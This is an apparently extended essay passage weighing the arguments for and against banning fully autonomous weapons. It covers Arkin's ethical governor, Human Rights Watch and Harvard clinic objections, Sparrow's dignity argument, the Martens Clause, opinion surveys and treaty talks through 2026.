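Such a rule would carry risks. Sensors would mistake some small adults for children, and the boy might kill soldiers or civilians the robot was there to protect. An armed group that discovered the rule might also recruit more children. But a compassionate soldier faces the same risks, and a commander could at least weigh them calmly beforehand. The rule would also apply to every robot every day, whereas mercy at a checkpoint depends on who is on duty and what happened to him that morning.

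Human Rights Watch and the clinic doubt that a programmer could reproduce the human inclination to avoid killing in all its "complexity and nuance". This objection is stronger when nobody has foreseen the reason for mercy. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench and could have shot him, but did not, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, and it is hard to imagine an officer writing a rule to protect him. Developers could perhaps train a model on many examples of mercy instead of writing rules, but they would then find it harder to predict when the weapon would fire.

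I think the foreseeable cases, such as the child, the family in the car and the wounded man on the ground, matter more for civilians. Rules could cover much of this if a robot's sensors were good enough for it to apply them. But someone in authority would have to want those rules, whereas Orwell could decide for himself not to shoot.

### When the order is the crime

Human Rights Watch and the clinic warn that fully autonomous weapons could be "perfect tools" for a government that wants to kill civilians. They argue that even hardened troops may eventually turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, while a leader with robots would not have to fear this.

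Historical cases partly support this argument. In Romania in December 1989, soldiers shot protesters in Timișoara, but within days the army changed sides and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His army took part in the massacre that June under a new commander, and the government later imprisoned Xu. Soldiers' compassion does not always stop a tyrant, but he can never be sure that it won't, and that uncertainty may restrain him.

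A robot with Arkin's governor could also refuse an unlawful order, and more reliably than most soldiers. Arkin listed armies' reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections he had to answer. But the robot would refuse only as long as the people in charge of its software wanted it to. Arkin's design lets two people with the right codes override the governor, so a dictator could have two people do that, or he could order robots without a governor.

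Some human soldiers abuse civilians they were told to protect, and others spare people they were told to kill. Obedient robots would do neither. They might therefore save civilians in an army that means to obey the law but struggles to control its troops, provided the robots could recognise civilians. Under a government like Ceaușescu's, they would probably kill more civilians, because there would be no soldiers to change sides.

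## If robots did kill fewer civilians, should they still be banned?

If Arkin is right, engineers could build robots that recognise civilians, wait when they are unsure, and kill fewer innocent people than soldiers would in the same fights. Most of the objections so far would then lose their force, because they depend on robots making worse mistakes than people. But Docherty and her colleagues also raise objections that don't depend on this. Some concern consequences that Arkin's comparison leaves out, and others would apply even to a robot that never shot the wrong person.

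### Half the deaths, three times the attacks

Arkin compares a robot with a soldier in the same situation. But the number of civilians killed in a war also depends on how many attacks there are, and robots might change that too.

In a hypothetical war, human soldiers carry out 100 attacks that kill two civilians each on average, so 200 civilians die. Robots halve the deaths to one per attack. But the government no longer has to worry about its own soldiers dying, so it orders 300 attacks, and 300 civilians die. In this example, robots reduce civilian deaths only if the army makes fewer than 200 attacks.

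Stephen Goose, then director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, warned in 2015 that leaders who need not fear losing soldiers would go to war more readily. Most respondents to a survey that Arkin's laboratory ran for the US Army agreed. Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reported that 69 percent expected robots to make wars easier to start and only 5 percent expected the opposite, though these are only guesses.

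In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, accepted that robotic weapons make war more likely but pointed out that drones with human pilots have the same effect. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic note in *Making the Case* that remotely operated drones already keep soldiers out of danger, so armies can do without autonomous weapons. This weakens their own argument, because if drones already protect soldiers, autonomy may not make war much more tempting than it already is.

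Autonomy would let armies use far more of these weapons at once. A piloted drone needs a crew and a lot of satellite bandwidth, which limit how many an army can fly. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could also react to each other faster than people could intervene. Human Rights Watch and the clinic warn that one malfunction in a swarm could trigger a massive attack and a response in kind.

A lower threshold for war could sometimes help civilians. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Belgium withdrew its troops after Rwandan soldiers killed ten of them, and other governments were unwilling to risk their own. A government with capable robots might have intervened. Still, governments rarely go to war mainly to rescue foreign civilians, so this possibility does little to offset the risk of more wars.

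### Who answers for a mistake?

Even a robot that outperformed soldiers would sometimes kill the wrong people. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that the law might hold nobody responsible for those deaths.

A crime normally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent. A robot that kills a family cannot have intended to, and punishing it would be pointless. Its commander did not order that particular killing, so he is directly guilty only if he deployed the robot to commit a crime. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But the robot has committed no crime, and its commander may have had no way to foresee what it would do. The victims could try to sue, but in the United States the government is presumptively immune, as are contractors who built the weapon to the government's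 specifications.

Arkin replied in 2013 that a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. He would hold scientists, industrialists and policymakers to account as well as commanders and soldiers. Arkin was describing who should answer for a robot's errors, while the two organisations were describing whom a court could convict, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. His responsibility advisor would help in some cases by recording who authorised an attack, but it would help least when the robot did something nobody had authorised or foreseen.

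But human control does not guarantee accountability either. After the USS Vincennes killed all 290 people on the Iranian airliner, the United States eventually paid the victims' families $61.8 million, but the Navy court-martialled nobody. After American pilots shot down the two Black Hawks over Iraq, killing 26 people, the Air Force court-martialled one radar officer, and the court acquitted him. The laws of war mostly do not punish honest mistakes, and with robots, a larger share of wrongful killings would count as mistakes.

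Governments could close much of the accountability gap by making a state or a commander liable for whatever their robots do. *Making the Case* suggests that a treaty banning the weapons could hold anyone who broke it responsible for the weapon's actions. A treaty that allowed the weapons under certain conditions could contain the same rule. The gap is therefore a good reason for new law, but not a decisive reason for a ban. Human Rights Watch and the clinic doubt that many governments would agree to compensate every victim regardless of fault. They may be right, but governments that refuse to do so are also unlikely to agree to a ban.

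### Does a killing need a moral agent?

Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that only a moral agent, someone who can understand moral reasons and deserve blame for ignoring them, should decide to take a life. They say an ethical governor could not make a robot a moral agent, because the robot would still be following algorithms, without consciousness or free will.

Arkin agrees that the robot would not be a moral agent. He disagrees about whether this matters if fewer civilians die.

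The two organisations also appeal to human dignity. They argue that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life, so letting it decide who dies treats people as though their lives had little worth. They quote Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, who wrote that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. Heyns thought that if this objection was sound, no level of technical competence could overcome it.

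But people in war are already killed without much regard for their dignity. A gunner may know nothing about the people his shell will hit. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim before he dies, it rules out many existing weapons as well as robots.

### Sparrow's two rounds

Sparrow tried to find a version of the dignity argument that avoids this difficulty. He began by dividing the debate between Arkin and his critics into two "rounds".

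In the first round, Arkin lists the advantages of robots, and his critics reply that robots cannot judge context. Arkin then proposes the governor, with a human supervisor who can step in. Sparrow thinks the critics win this round. He argues that ethics depends on understanding what actions mean, including why murder is evil, and that no list of rules can capture this. He adds that a robot that has to consult a human loses its speed and cannot operate without radio contact. A robot that cannot make ethical judgments is also unlikely to know which judgments to refer to a human.

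One of Arkin's stronger replies is to restrict robots to narrow missions. Sparrow agrees that this could work for hunting submarines, or for attacking tanks and aircraft in a defined area, where there are few civilians and sensors can readily distinguish the targets. He therefore rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, though he still worries about how they would recognise an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight.

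Sparrow rejects Arkin's other reply, that robots only need to do better than soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard for such killings is perfection, even though soldiers seldom meet it. In his view, doing better than soldiers would satisfy only someone who cares about nothing but the number of deaths.

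The example is convincing because the soldier could have been more careful. But a commander who must choose between soldiers and robots knows that some of his soldiers will kill civilians unlawfully, as some soldiers in every large army have. Refusing to use robots would not prevent all such deaths, and a standard of perfection would rule out soldiers as well as robots.

Sparrow's own argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war an attacker must treat his enemy as a person. A soldier who shoots a man because that man is fighting him is responding to something about the man, and the man could understand why. If a robot chooses the target, nobody has that relationship with the man it targets.

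Sparrow himself raises an objection to this argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom it will kill either, yet most people regard the missile as his tool. If the robot is also a tool, the relationship exists between the officer and the people the robot kills. The argument then depends on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse, for example, is a war crime because people share an understanding that it degrades him, even though it causes him no pain. Sparrow believes most people feel the same about sending a robot to kill someone, which he compares to treating the person "like vermin". He admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like, but considers it strong enough to justify a ban.

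The comparison with corpses leaves out the deaths a ban could cause. Nobody dies because armies must respect the dead, but if robots really did spare civilians, some civilians would die because of a ban meant to show respect for the enemy fighters the robots would target. Sparrow considers the reply that civilians might prefer the robots, and says that people who must choose between two armed threats have not freely consented to either. He is right about consent, but their choice would still be good evidence about which threat was worse for them.

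### The public conscience

International law takes shared moral feeling into account through the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Under the clause, when treaties have no specific rule for a case, people are still protected by custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that the clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with fully autonomous weapons. They say these weapons conflict with the principles of humanity because they lack compassion and would struggle to protect civilians, and with public conscience because many people find them shocking. Opponents reply that the clause is a "failsafe" for gaps in the law, and that the general rules on distinction and proportionality leave few gaps.

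Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal. Human Rights Watch and the clinic fall back on a more modest reading, in which it guides the interpretation of other rules. Their best precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The clause influenced those negotiations, but states still had to agree on a protocol. This suggests the clause is more useful as an argument for a new treaty than as proof that a weapon is already illegal.

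As evidence of public conscience, *Losing Humanity* cited Arkin's own survey. It quoted his finding that killing by an autonomous robot was "unacceptable to more than half of the participants". Moshkina and Arkin had recruited people in 2007 through robotics conferences and newsletters, magazine articles and online groups. Of the 430 whose answers they used, 54 percent had experience in robotics research. The survey asked whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot. These are the shares who agreed:

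| | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across six roles, from reconnaissance to combat | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Average across four situations that involve taking life | 68% | 56% | 33% |

The survey was a clever choice of evidence, because so many of its respondents were roboticists, who might have been expected to favour the robots. Only 25 percent of respondents with no background in robotics, policymaking or the military accepted autonomous robots in situations that involved taking life.

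The survey is still a poor measure of the world's conscience, partly because people chose whether to take part. The share who did not accept autonomous robots includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Nearly a third of participants did not accept human soldiers in the same situations, so some of the opposition was to killing in general.

The survey also had no question about robots that killed fewer civilians. Respondents were told to assume that robots would follow the same laws as soldiers, yet 67 percent still called the risk to civilians a significant concern. Some of that 67 percent might accept the robots if experience removed that concern.

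Later polls have a similar limitation. *Making the Case* cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56 percent opposed the weapons. About a third of all respondents said their main reason was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. That objection would still apply if Arkin's robots succeeded, but most respondents did not give it as their main reason. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in experiments published in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if doing so would protect American troops. Public conscience seems to depend a good deal on how the pollster describes the weapon.

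### Precision bombs and the case for research

In 2013 Arkin accused Human Rights Watch of contradicting itself. He wrote that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the organisation had treated using precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative because they put fewer civilians at risk. If robots could also reduce civilian deaths, the same reasoning might make it a duty to use them. He thought researchers should find out whether robots could do this before anyone banned them.

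There is no strict contradiction, because a person chooses the target of a precision-guided bomb, and the guidance makes the bomb more likely to hit that target. Human Rights Watch's 2003 report *Off Target* found that 50 American strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders during the invasion killed dozens of civilians but none of the leaders. The bombs were accurate, but American forces had poor information about where the leaders were. An autonomous weapon would take over choosing the target, which is the step that failed in these strikes.

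Arkin's charge succeeds against anyone who objects to the robots only because of civilian deaths, since that person would have to drop the objection if evidence showed that robots killed fewer civilians. Human Rights Watch can avoid this problem by basing its objection on dignity and moral agency, but it then has to admit that it would oppose the robots even if they saved lives.

The two sides made their cases in paired articles in 2015. In Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, Arkin called the present level of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and warned that a ban would abandon a possible remedy too early. Goose, writing for Human Rights Watch, answered that it would be irresponsible to wait until the weapons had done harm. He thought the weapons would spread worldwide once armies had them, and that a ban would stigmatize them, which might restrain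 even countries that refused to sign.

Goose and *Making the Case* both appeal to the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to the environment. Under this principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty to justify delaying affordable measures against a serious or irreversible threat. Nobody has proved that engineers can or can't make these weapons safe, so Human Rights Watch wants governments to act without waiting for proof.

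Arkin could use the same principle against a ban, since the deaths of civilians whom robots would have saved are irreversible too. The better argument for precaution is that a ban is easier to undo than an arms race. Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions in 2025, and the Baltic states, Finland and Poland announced that year that they would leave the treaty against landmines. Governments can evidently abandon a ban when they think they need a weapon, but it is much harder to persuade them all to give up one that they and their enemies already own.

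Arkin was more cautious than his reputation suggests. In 2013 he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and wrote that he was "not averse" to an outright ban. In 2015 he said he could accept a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties.

Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban, which he argued would be unenforceable, noting that Pope Innocent II had failed to get rid of the crossbow in 1139. But a moratorium would be just as hard to enforce. He also wanted to halt development while research continued, and the two are hard to separate in military robotics. Goose, who faced the same problem, would ban only research that is explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons or has no other use. That would leave work on recognising civilians largely untouched.

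Arkin also mentioned an option that would avoid much of the dispute. Engineers could build software that advises soldiers on the ethics of an attack, or a cruise missile that can call off a strike on its own. A human would still choose the target, and the machine could only prevent a killing. If this saved as many civilians as a fully autonomous weapon, banning fully autonomous weapons would not lead to more civilian deaths. Arkin did not test that possibility, because he compared robots with unaided soldiers.

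### From a total ban to a narrower one

Both sides have since moved closer. In 2019 Arkin joined the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, who support a ban, in proposing a moratorium of about five years on autonomous weapons designed to kill people. They allowed for exceptions and called for research into how technology could reduce harm to civilians.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic no longer ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, published in April 2025 with Docherty as lead author, they called for a treaty that would prohibit systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people. It would regulate the rest. A weapon that hunted submarines under adequate human control might therefore be legal, which fits the narrow missions Sparrow found most plausible.

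The 2025 report also looks beyond the battlefield. Docherty warned that police and border guards would use autonomous weapons too, and the report examines threats to privacy, peaceful assembly and equal treatment as well as to life. Arkin's case for robots barely applies here, since he defended them for wars between states. Outside war, police may normally kill only as a last resort to protect life, a far stricter standard than the laws of war impose on soldiers. Even in Moshkina and Arkin's survey, only 30 percent accepted an autonomous robot for crowd control.

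Governments have not agreed on an answer. Before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". By the middle of the week, 98 states had backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).
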